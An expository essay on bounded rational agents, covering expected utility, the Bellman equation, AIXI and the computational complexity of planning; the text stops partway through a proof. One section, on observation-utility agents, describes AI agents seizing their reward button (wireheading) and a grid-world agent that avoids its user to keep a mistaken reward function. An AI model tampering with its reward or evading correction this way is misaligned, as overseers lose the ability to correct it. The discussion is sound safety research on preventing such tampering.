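# Bounded agents: why being able to judge value does not mean being able to maximise it

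## Utility, prediction and planning: the terms needed

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power to decide what to do. Every person, firm and computer program is one. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, mostly describes an agent without these limits, who knows how good each outcome would be, assigns it a probability, and picks the act with the best average result. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study how much of that description still holds when deciding takes effort. Much of the difficulty lies in explaining why an agent that can tell exactly how good any outcome is may still be unable to choose the best course of action.

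*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, gives the example of someone offering £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. Hardly anyone would win the money, although the answer, 181 times 457, follows from facts about multiplication that everyone accepts and can be checked with a pencil. Chess is a larger example. The rules settle who has won a finished game, and Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force a draw. Two players without limits would therefore agree a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move. Real players have to play the game because they can't work out the result in advance.

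### Values, plans and predictions

*Outcome utility* is a number for how good a complete outcome is by the agent's own standards, such as the eight out of ten a family gives its holiday afterwards. This number is often a sum of *rewards*, one for each step. For example, a day at the beach might add two points and a day of rain none. Some utilities can't be split up this way, because a later event can change the value of earlier ones, as when a quarrel on the last evening spoils the days before it. But most planning theory assumes a sum, sometimes with less weight on later rewards.

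An *action path* is a complete sequence of actions from now to the end of the period considered, such as the directions for a drive, fixed before setting off: left at the church, straight on at the lights, right at the garage. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation, such as "take the ring road unless there is a jam". The two are equivalent when nothing is uncertain. They differ when chance is involved, because a policy lets the driver respond to traffic instead of following turns fixed in advance.

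The *horizon* is the number of future steps that count, or that the agent considers. A household that shops once a week plans its meals with a horizon of seven days. A *rollout* is a step-by-step prediction of where a course of action leads, as when someone imagines an awkward phone call reply by reply before dialling.

A *value function* gives the total reward an agent can expect from a situation onward, given how it will act. A second-year medical student earns nothing this year, but her position has a high value if she is going to finish her training and earn a doctor's salary, and a much lower value if she is going to drop out. The *optimal* value function assumes that the agent acts in the best possible way from that point. Agents rarely have this function, so they use an *estimated value*, which is an imperfect guess at it.

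### The ideal rule

In these terms the ideal rule for choosing is short: predict the consequences of every action path, weight them by probability, and take the first step of the best policy. Write $\pi$ for a policy, $\omega$ for a complete course of events over $m$ steps, $P(\omega \mid \pi)$ for the probability of those events if the agent follows $\pi$, and $U(\omega)$ for their outcome utility. The best policy is then

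$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\omega} P(\omega \mid \pi)\, U(\omega), \qquad U(\omega) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m ,$$

where "arg max" picks out the policy that makes the sum largest and $r_1$ to $r_m$ are the rewards at each step.

The principle of maximising expected utility is a criterion. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that it specifies which act an agent should choose, but not the process that leads to the choice. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that an agent can in principle find the best policy by going through every possible behaviour, if it knows its environment exactly and the possible actions, observations and steps are all finite in number. He adds that this is unremarkable, because the unrealistic assumption of a fully known environment makes the problem trivial.

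The same policy also comes out of a calculation that starts at the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the optimal value of being in situation $s$ with step $t$ still to take. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates each value to the values one step later:

$$V_t(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r(s') + V_{t+1}(s') \,\bigr], \qquad V_{m+1} = 0 .$$

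The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each situation $s'$ that might follow action $a$, it adds the reward $s'$ brings to the value of being there. It then averages these sums, weighted by the probability of each situation, and selects the action with the largest average. The calculation starts after the last step, where the value is zero because there is no reward left to earn.

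The equation works only if $s$ contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Hutter guarantees this by treating the agent's whole history of actions and observations as the situation, but this means that no situation ever occurs twice.

### Eight paths, worked by hand

A gardener has three weeks left in the strawberry season. Each week she either picks and sells (P) or tends the plants and sells nothing (T). Fruit she leaves longer brings in more. Suppose she knows the takings exactly, in tens of pounds.

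| Path | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, P, P | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| P, P, T | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| P, T, P | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| P, T, T | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| T, P, P | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| T, P, T | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| T, T, P | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| T, T, T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Listing the paths shows that the best total is 12, from tending twice and then picking. She should therefore tend first, even though picking would bring in 5 this week and tending would bring in nothing.

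To work backwards, she begins with the third week, where picking is always better. It is worth 1 after P, P; 4 after P, T; 2 after T, P; and 12 after T, T. These are the values of the four situations she might be in. In the second week, if she picked in the first, she can pick again for 2 + 1 = 3 or tend for 0 + 4 = 4, so that situation has a value of 4. If she tended in the first, she can pick for 6 + 2 = 8 or tend for 0 + 12 = 12, so the value is 12. In the first week, picking gives 5 + 4 = 9 and tending gives 0 + 12 = 12, so she tends, as before. The calculation took seven comparisons and still used all eight leaves of the tree, and every extra week would double the number of leaves.

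The outcome depends heavily on the horizon. A gardener who took the larger reward each week would pick three times and finish with 8. One who planned two weeks ahead, and replanned each week, would also pick first (5 + 2 against 0 + 6), but would then tend and finish with 9. In Hutter's starker example, an agent playing chess is rewarded only when it has won a game. If it maximises only the next reward, it will play very badly, and counting the pieces on the board after each move to give it earlier feedback would not solve the problem.

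The same method works when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that fruit left for two weeks rots before the gardener can pick it. The 12 in the table becomes an average of 6. If she tends in the first week, she now does best to pick in both remaining weeks, for 8. In the first week she therefore compares 5 + 4 = 9 for picking with 0 + 8 = 8 for tending, and should pick instead of tending. Her best first choice has changed because her prediction about the third week has changed, even though she values money exactly as she did before.

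### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, extends the rule to an agent that, unlike the gardener, does not know the odds or even what kind of world it is in. It assumes only that the environment is generated by some computable process, that is, one that a computer program could carry out. Every program that fits the agent's history so far remains a candidate, and a candidate $q$ receives the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. The agent then applies the ideal rule to this weighted mixture, maximising over its own actions and averaging over the environment's responses in the order in which they would occur. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. But AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work out its choices exactly, however long it runs.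 Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the environments AIXI considers are all computable while AIXI itself is not, so it has to stand outside the world on which it acts. Hutter also constructs a computable version, AIXItl, which outdoes (by his formal measure of intelligence) any other agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and runs for at most $t$ steps per decision. Its own computing time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which makes it impractical for programs of any interesting length.

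### Which problems count as hard

A problem counts as computable even if the program that solves it would take billions of years to finish. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems more finely, by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if such an algorithm solves it. For a problem of size 50, an algorithm whose number of steps is the cube of the size takes 125,000 steps, whereas one that takes $2^{50}$ steps takes about 1.1 quadrillion. Raising the size to 51 adds about 6% to the first figure and doubles the second.

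P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can *check* a proposed "yes" in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates the difference with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in an instant by looking up its 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group, and there are far too many to try.

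A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to rewrite any instance of a known hard problem as an instance of the new one. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities, is NP-hard and is similar to the problem of maximising value. Anyone can add up the length of a tour to judge exactly how good it is, without learning whether a shorter tour exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a particular list of cities may be easy.

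Whether P equals NP is still an open question, and as of December 2026 Computational Complexity ranks it as the biggest in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but until someone proves it, a proof that a planning problem is NP-hard shows the problem to be intractable only on that assumption. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, two classes defined by counting additions and multiplications, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes that conjecture as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, long regarded as a warm-up for it. The new proofs do not settle whether P equals NP.

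### Two proverbs

Decision theorists recognised the practical difficulty with the ideal rule before complexity theory had terms for it. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, still supplies the standard axioms for expected utility. Savage introduces his scheme with the example of a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Each act has one consequence if the egg is good and another if it is rotten, and Savage defines an act as such an assignment of consequences to states of the world.

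Savage treats a chain of decisions as a single choice among policies, made once and for all. For example, a cook who ruins an omelette must still decide what to eat. Savage therefore replaces the act "break into bowl" with several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast in case of disaster.

Savage sums up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its logical end, the first proverb would require a person to consider every conceivable policy for the rest of his life, in its smallest details, and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond what a human being can do, not because the person might later regret the choice. He says the same of planning a picnic or playing a game of chess by the principle, even after cutting the states and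 acts to the narrowest reasonable limits.

Savage nevertheless builds his theory on the first proverb, "look before you leap". He argues that crossing a bridge when one comes to it means artificially confining attention to a world small enough that one *can* look before leaping there. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that later Bayesians dropped this restriction and treat Savage's axioms as binding everywhere. Binmore takes the impossible part of looking before leaping to be checking in advance how one's beliefs would respond to every piece of information that might arrive, and adjusting them until they agree. This goes somewhat beyond Savage's passage, which is about choosing among policies, but both tasks exceed what a person can do. Savage could formulate no criteria for selecting small worlds, and suspected that the choice depends on judgement and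 experience that no complete set of general principles could capture.

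## What direct access to value does and does not give an agent

The gardener in the strawberry example could look up the takings for any path in her table, but she still had to compare the paths. "Direct access to value" can mean the ability to score a finished outcome, a situation partway through, or an action the agent could take now. Depending on which of these abilities it has, an agent may be no better off than the gardener, or much better off.

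| What the gardener can score | Example | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A finished season | T, T, P brings in 12 | Search all eight paths for the best one |
| A situation part of the way through | After tending in week 1, the rest of the season is worth 12; after picking, it is worth 4 | Work out where each action leads, add this week's takings and compare |
| An action now | Tending is worth 12 and picking is worth 9 | Choose the larger number |

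If she has the optimal value of each situation, she only has to look one week ahead, but she must know what picking and tending lead to. If she has scores for actions, she needs neither, and someone who had never seen a strawberry plant could do as well as she does by following the scores. All the scores in the table are exact, but they differ in how much planning has already gone into them.

### A lock with 30 dials

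Suppose a lock has 30 dials with ten digits each, and an agent sets them from left to right. One sequence opens the lock and scores 1, and all the others score 0. The agent can score any finished sequence instantly and perfectly. But there are $10^{30}$ sequences, and one with 29 correct digits scores 0, just like one with none. Each failure therefore rules out only one sequence and gives no hint about where to look next. At a billion sequences a second, trying them all would take about 32 trillion years.

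If the agent has the optimal value function instead, it can open the lock in 30 steps by looking up at most 300 values. Once it has set some of the dials, the value is 1 if those digits match the start of the combination, because the best continuation then opens the lock, and 0 otherwise. The agent looks up the value of each digit on the first dial, chooses the digit with value 1, and does the same for each remaining dial.

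Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove a result of this kind for programs that generate text. In their simplest case, only one string of $D$ binary digits is acceptable, and a generator proposes digits at random. A program that checks only finished strings needs $D \cdot 2^D$ calls to the generator on average, since each attempt takes $D$ calls and succeeds with probability $1/2^D$. A program with a perfect "process verifier", which reports whether any continuation of a partial string would be acceptable, can keep or redraw each digit as it comes and needs only $2D$ calls on average. For 30 digits, that is 60 calls instead of about 32 billion. The process verifier in this problem is the optimal value function.

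The lock is an extreme case. If its score were the number of correct digits, the agent could turn one dial at a time and finish in fewer than 300 tries, even though the lock would still score only finished sequences. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes another version, a classic example in the study of agents that learn from rewards. In this version, a wrong action ends the attempt and only the last correct action earns a reward. A learner that explores without adapting to what it has seen must guess every step correctly in a single attempt, and its losses grow exponentially with the number of steps. But a learner that notes where each attempt ended can find the right action for the first step, then the second, and so on. With ten digits per dial, it would fail at most 270 times. Scores for finished outcomes are therefore much more useful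 when similar plans have similar scores, or when the agent can observe something else along the way.

### The planning inside a value function

With the optimal value function, an agent can open the lock quickly because the function already contains the combination. If a 7 on the first dial has value 1, then some setting of the other 29 dials opens the lock, and working that out from the scores of finished sequences requires solving the rest of the problem. The same is true of planning in general, because the Bellman equation defines the value of a situation by the best action at every later step. An agent that knows these values and what each action leads to can read off the best policy one step at a time. So if finding the best policy is hard, calculating the exact values must be hard too.

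Botta and colleagues also give a more formal example. Given a list of whole numbers and a target, the task is to choose some of the numbers so that they add up exactly to the target. Checking a choice only requires adding up the chosen numbers, but finding a correct one is NP-hard. With a perfect process verifier, an agent could find one in a number of calls proportional to the length of the list, so the verifier can't itself run in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

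Assuming that an agent has an exact optimal value function therefore means assuming that someone has already done the planning. Sometimes this is true. The locksmith knows the combination, and the gardener might inherit a notebook from a grandmother who had tried everything. But for most large problems, nobody has done the planning. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, so even writing down one value for each is impractical.

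Learning the values from experience doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose the agent sets the first dial, turns the other 29 at random many times, and counts how often the lock opens. After a correct first digit the chance of success is $10^{-29}$, and after a wrong one it is zero. An agent that knew this difference exactly could use it to open the lock, but one that had to estimate it would need about $10^{29}$ rollouts before it could expect to see one success. Until then, its estimated value for every first digit would be zero. Most problems are easier than this, and a rough estimate often helps, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve the differences that matter. Botta and colleagues make a similar caveat about verifiers trained in practice, whose accuracy probably depends on how unfamiliar the partial string is.

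### Does a planner need a value function?

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, and Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued about this online. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes (2021) had described a hypothetical agent with four parts: a world-model that predicts what would happen, a planner that makes plans, a value function that evaluates the predictions, and a reward function, written by the programmers, that calculates the rewards from which the value function learns. Byrnes warned that the value function would differ from the reward function, partly because the two take different inputs. The reward function's only input might be whether someone is pressing a button, while the value function evaluates any concept in the agent's world-model, much as a person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite.

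Demski replied, in the comments on *My AGI Threat Model*, that nobody should want the value function to equal the reward function. If an agent is rewarded for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent is about to go down. He argued that a value function should be judged by whether it solves the Bellman equation for a given reward function and world-model.

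Byrnes then described an extreme case, in which the planner does rollouts arbitrarily far ahead and the value function scores each one as a whole. Demski answered that such an agent doesn't need a separate value function, because it can add up the rewards along each rollout, assuming it has access to the reward function. Byrnes questioned that assumption because, in a complicated world, the agent has to predict the reward function's output, which may depend on something as hard to foresee as whether a human will be pleased. But he accepted Demski's point about terminology, and his post now compares the value function with the sum of the rewards.

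Demski's claim is correct about what an agent needs in principle. An agent facing the lock with a reward function and perfect rollouts has everything his argument requires, but it still has $10^{30}$ rollouts to run. Byrnes's separate objection is that the agent may give the wrong score even to the rollouts it completes.

Byrnes thinks people use both methods, and gives the example of a trip to buy candy. At first, someone puts on her shoes because she pictures herself eating candy ten minutes later. After many trips, she puts them on out of habit, because her brain has stored the idea that good things follow. She can also combine the two methods by planning a few steps ahead to a situation that brings no immediate reward but has a high stored value. A bounded agent can therefore plan with only short rollouts if its stored values are good enough.

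### Value as expected utility

Later in the same discussion, Demski proposed a more general way to understand Byrnes's value function, using the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Most versions of decision theory start with a utility for each complete outcome and calculate averages from there. Jeffrey and Bolker instead assign a desirability to events of any size. An event's desirability must equal the average desirability of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities.

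Suppose a place at medical school leads to a career worth 10 with probability 0.8, and to dropping out, worth 2, with probability 0.2. The place is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. On Demski's reading, the value of a situation is the expected utility of the event "I wind up in this specific situation", at least once the calculated values have stopped changing. The agent doesn't need a list of utilities for complete outcomes. It can also assign values to events that aren't its own situations, such as a change in student loan rules.

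A new prediction alone can change the value, as it did with the gardener's rotting fruit. If the student learns that half of each class drops out, her place is worth only 6, and she could not have learned this from direct access to her own desires. Demski therefore suggested judging a value function by whether its predictions are reliably good and almost never catastrophically wrong, not just right on average.

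### Judging the future by present standards

During the exchange Demski also said he would prefer the agent to have the reward function itself rather than a learned model of it. He was thinking of a proposal about which function should judge the agent's predictions.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that agents built to maximise expected rewards will often work at cross-purposes to humans. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem using a version of AIXI whose programmers press a button to reward it whenever they like what it does. AIXI would get the most reward by taking control of the button, which is known as *wireheading*. Moving the button into a sealed box inside the agent wouldn't help. Even if the box were intelligent and punished every attempt to interfere with it, an agent that understood its situation would still have a motive to seize it.

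The agent loses its motive to seize the box if it uses the box to evaluate the predicted outcomes of its plans before it acts. The plan to seize the box then gets a low score by the box's present standards. Dewey calls this an *observation-utility* agent. It evaluates a predicted future by its current utility function, whereas a reward maximiser evaluates it by the reward it would receive in that future.

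Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference as a change of one subscript. Let $S_t$ be the situation at step $t$, $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that step, and $k$ the present step. The agent stops maximising the first sum and maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k).$$

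A small grid world illustrates the effect. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The agent changes the reward function when it steps on certain tiles, and passing the user corrects it. A standard reward maximiser changes the function so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects everything.

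An agent that judges by its present function behaves in one of two ways, depending on how it plans. If it foresees how a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user, protects the mistaken function and gathers rocks. If it plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Judging by the present function removes the motive to inflate the reward, but it can create a motive to preserve an error in that function.

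These results also depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption fails if, for example, the agent could win other people's cooperation by visibly changing its own goals.

The designers still have to specify the utility function. Dewey's answer is an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and learns about it from evidence. It gives an action $a$ the score

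$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h),$$

where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability, given that history, that $U$ is the right utility function. Each possible future therefore counts according to what the agent would by then have reason to believe about value. That might seem to bring the temptation to tamper back in. But as *Value learners & wireheading*, an online post about the proposal, points out, the rule $P(U \mid h)$ determines in advance which events can change the utility function. Demski and Garrabrant see a remaining danger in an agent that locates value correctly in human preferences and then changes the preferences, perhaps with a drug that makes people want nothing but the drug.

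For a bounded agent, the important part of Dewey's formula is the first sum, which runs over every possible history. The recommendation to use observation-utility agents was about what should judge outcomes. These agents have the first kind of access, to the value of complete predicted outcomes, but they still have to find a good one. With no other help, an observation-utility agent would be no better at opening the lock than any other agent.

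### Selection and control

The usefulness of a score also depends on whether the agent can try again. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimisation on roughly this basis. A *selection* process can produce any candidate, get feedback on how good it is and try another, and only its final output matters. An example is a program that tests thousands of bridge designs in simulation and prints the best one. A *control* process gets one attempt and can't return to an earlier state. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path, so every adjustment affects both how well it does and which paths it can still take.

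A perfect scorer of finished outcomes is useful for selection if the agent can easily make many trials. It helps little with control, because the score comes only after every decision has been made. If one wrong sequence destroyed the lock's contents, even the agent with 32 trillion years to spare would have to know the combination before it started.

A thermostat controls temperature well without scoring anything. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. It doesn't consider alternatives or estimate how comfortable the room will be in an hour. Demski notes that it would remain a controller even if its measurements were perfect. It can do without access to value because its designer gave it a good policy, and the problem is simple enough for one short rule to cover. The agent at the lock, by contrast, can judge outcomes perfectly but has no policy.

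A chess program combines selection and control. It can't take back a move in a real game, so it has to play each one well. Before moving, it searches many continuations on an internal board, where it can take back any move. Demski describes this kind of search inside a controller as the best known way to build very powerful controllers. It works especially well in chess because the program has the exact rules, so any line that is legal on its internal board is also legal in the game. In most other settings, the search is limited by the agent's model of the world.

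The program also has to choose carefully which position to examine next, because time spent on one position is no longer available for others.

Some processes can go back a few steps. When Botta and colleagues had a language model write test cases for Python functions, they let it erase the last few pieces of text when a trained verifier judged that it had gone wrong. This improved accuracy and saved computation. A writer can also delete what isn't working in a draft until she sends it.

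Demski doesn't claim to have a precise boundary between selection and control. He considers defining selection by perfect feedback, but many search algorithms work with noisy scores. He also considers defining it by whether earlier choices affect later ones, but a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds leaves the machines unchanged, and Demski still counts this as control because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a process more than two kinds of process, and says he is still somewhat confused. The distinction is useful here even without a sharp boundary, because what matters to a bounded agent is how many attempts it gets and what it loses on each one.

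A person choosing a career gets few attempts, and each can take decades. She may know exactly what she wants from her working life, and at seventy she may be able to say precisely how good it was. But she can't spend thirty years as a doctor, judge the result, and then go back and try carpentry instead. She can do some selection by imagining each career, though her model of medicine is much worse than a chess program's model of chess. Spending a summer working in a hospital would improve it. If she changes career at forty, she gets a second attempt, but the first will have altered her skills, her savings and perhaps what she enjoys. A university careers office that follows thousands of graduates can select better, since it can compare many careers after the fact. Its records would help her predict, but they describe other people, many of whom entered a job market that no longer exists.

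## The computational cost of searching every course of action

An agent that chooses among $k$ actions at each of $H$ steps has $k^H$ action paths to compare. For the lock with 30 dials, that is $10^{30}$ paths, which would take about 32 trillion years to score. A computer a million times faster could handle only six more dials in the same time.

When outcomes depend on chance, there are far more possibilities to search, because the agent has to choose among policies, which specify an action for every possible run of outcomes so far. If each action can turn out in two ways, a policy for 30 steps has to cover $2^{30} - 1$ such runs, or about 1.07 billion. With ten possible actions for each run, the number of policies has more than a billion digits.

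### Counting states instead of paths

These figures can greatly overstate the work, because many paths lead to the same place. A delivery driver who has reached the bridge faces the same choices whichever streets she took to get there, so she needs to work out the best route from the bridge only once. Working backwards with the Bellman equation avoids repeating this work. Suppose the world has 1,000 states, or distinct situations, and the agent knows exactly where each action leads and what it earns. The agent then compares ten actions in each state at each of 30 steps, a total of 300,000 operations, which a computer finishes in less than a thousandth of a second. If each action could lead by chance to any of the 1,000 states, averaging over the possible outcomes would raise the total to 300 million operations, which would still take less than a second.

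But few interesting worlds have only 1,000 states. A caretaker responsible for ten lamps, each on or off, already faces 1,024 states. With 100 lamps there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, so counting states instead of paths helps very little. This number matters when the lamps interact, for instance because each switch changes several lamps at once. If the lamps are independent, the caretaker can deal with each separately.

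Whether planning counts as tractable therefore depends on how the problem is described, because polynomial time means polynomial in the size of the description. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that, for many kinds of problem, an algorithm can construct a best policy in polynomial time if the description is a table listing every state. But a table for the 100 lamps would have about $10^{30}$ rows, whereas a list of what each switch does would fit on a page. The same calculation takes exponential time relative to the length of that list.

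*Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for some planning problems with very compact descriptions, provably no method can compute the best policy in polynomial time. An earlier report, *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997), separates planning problems that are "probably intractable", meaning intractable if certain widely held conjectures are true, from those that are provably intractable.

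### What the agent can observe

Unlike the driver at the bridge, who knows where she is, a doctor may not know which illness a patient has, and has to plan using test results that only make some illnesses more likely than others. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) established how much harder this uncertainty makes planning. A Markov decision process is a planning problem in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and possibly chance. The paper assumed that the problem's description lists every state, so the difficulty did not come from the number of states itself.

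The results place each version of the problem in a complexity class. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

If the agent always knows its state, planning is P-complete, so it is tractable, but adding processors probably won't speed it up dramatically because each stage of the calculation depends on the one before. If the outcomes of actions also involve no chance, many processors working in parallel can solve the problem very fast.

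If the agent observes nothing, it has to fix its whole action path in advance, and planning is NP-complete. Scoring a given path is easy, since the agent can update the probability of each state one step at a time. But there are $k^H$ paths, and no known method always finds a good one in polynomial time.

If the agent observes some things but not everything, planning is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more. Planning is harder with some observations than with none because the agent has to decide how to respond to each possible series of observations, and merely writing down such a policy can take exponential space. An agent that ignored its observations would have an easier problem but would usually get a worse result.

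Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered an agent that could do any amount of computing before it started to act. They found that even this agent most likely couldn't follow the best policy in a partly observed world if it had only polynomial time and memory while acting. The strawberry grower's grandmother could spend a thousand years preparing a notebook, and there might still be no notebook of manageable size that would let the grower quickly look up the right action each week.

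Planning is harder still when several agents share a goal but each sees only part of the situation. Two search parties without a radio, for example, must each plan around what the other might have found. The time needed to find the best joint plan provably grows faster than any polynomial as the problem gets larger, even when the number of steps to plan is smaller than the number of possible states.

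All these results assume a limited horizon, or at least a way to give less weight to the distant future when the agent can't see its state. Without a limit, an agent that knows only the probability of being in each state may need to know whether any plan, of any length, succeeds with a probability above some threshold. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows that this question is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. The agent could test all plans of one step, then all plans of two steps, and continue until it finds one that is good enough. If no such plan exists, the search will never end, and no general method can detect every such case.

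This result is less severe for an agent that discounts, giving each later reward less weight. Such an agent can ignore everything beyond some distant step and still get as close as it likes to the best value. Without discounting, even finding an approximately best plan is undecidable.

### Planning with a simulator

An agent that discounts future rewards can also avoid listing the states. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) gave the agent a simulator, a program that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. The agent tries each of its $k$ actions $C$ times in the simulator from its present state, then repeats this from each resulting state until it has a tree $H$ steps deep. It then works backwards through the tree as usual, using the average of the $C$ samples in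 place of the true average.

The amount of computation is of the order of $(kC)^H$, which does not depend on the number of states in the world, even if that number is infinite. The agent needs only the average value of what might happen after an action, and it can estimate that average well from a handful of samples, although they give a poor picture of all the possibilities. Opinion pollsters rely on the same fact when they question a thousand voters, whether the country has one million or a hundred million.

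However, the size of the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and three samples of each, a tree ten steps deep has about 60 million states at the bottom, and one 20 steps deep has about 3.7 quadrillion. A firm guarantee requires far more samples. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step, each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the agent wants to come within 0.1 of the best possible total, which can be as high as 10. The formula that Kearns and colleagues proved then gives a tree 101 steps deep with about 8.6 trillion samples of each action at every point, so the number of calls to the simulator has more than 1,300 digits.

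Smaller trees often work well enough in practice. The agent can sample less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors less important, and this cuts the running time to about its square root. It can also merge points in the tree that represent the same state, as the driver does at the bridge. But Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner that has only a simulator needs exponential time in the worst case. They describe a tree, equivalent to the lock with two positions on each dial, in which every state offers two actions and a single final state, chosen at random, carries the reward. To find that state, a planner must call the simulator a number of times proportional to $2^H$.

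The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, because it assumes the planner can't read the simulator's program. An agent that could read it might find the reward much sooner. The agent in the next result has much more help of this kind.

### When value follows a simple formula

Estate agents sometimes value a house at so much per square metre plus so much per bedroom. Floor area and number of bedrooms are *features*, and the price is *linear* in them, that is, a weighted sum. Someone who knows the features can work out the weights from a modest number of sales, and can then value every house in town. Suppose an optimal value function has this form, and the agent can compute the features of any state but doesn't know the weights. Theorists had already shown that such an agent needs relatively few samples to identify a good policy. The number of samples depends on the number of features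 and the length of the horizon, but not on the number of states. This gave reason to hope that the agent would also need little computation.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no efficient algorithm can reliably find a near-optimal plan, even when the best achievable value is a linear function of known features of each state, unless a widely believed conjecture (NP ≠ RP) is false. They did this by rewriting 3-SAT, a known hard problem, as a planning problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, with three variables in each condition. The task is to find out whether any assignment meets all the conditions.

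In one planning problem, a host has 100 possible guests and a long list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". Exactly one guest list meets them all.

A state is a guest list and the number of changes made so far. The list starts empty. In each state, the host finds the first condition that the current list breaks and has three possible actions, each of which changes the status of one of the three people the condition mentions. If Ann and Bob are off the list and Carol is on it, the host can add Ann, add Bob or remove Carol. The right list meets this condition, so it must differ from the current list on at least one of the three people. At least one action therefore brings the host a step closer to the right list, and the right choices reach it in at most 100 changes. But the condition doesn't show which action that is, and there are $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times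 10^{47}$, ways to make 100 such choices.

The rewards are all zero until the host finds the right list or runs out of steps. At that point the host receives a reward of 1 with probability

$$g(l, w) = \left(1 - \frac{l + \mathrm{dist}(w, w^*)}{H + v}\right)^{r},$$

and otherwise nothing. Here $l$ is the number of changes made, $w$ the present list, $w^*$ the right list, and $\mathrm{dist}(w, w^*)$ the number of people on whom they differ. There are $v$ people, the horizon $H$ is $v^r$, and $r$ is a whole number that the designer of the problem selects. With 100 people and $r = 3$, the horizon is a million steps. A host who goes straight to the right list is rewarded with a probability of at least 0.9997. A host who uses up all the steps has a chance of less than one in a trillion.

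The formula may look arbitrary, but it makes the value function simple. Each correct change raises $l$ by one and lowers the distance by one, so their sum stays the same all the way to the solution. The optimal value of any state is therefore just $g(l, w)$. Now write +1 for a person who is on a list and −1 for one who is off it. The distance becomes

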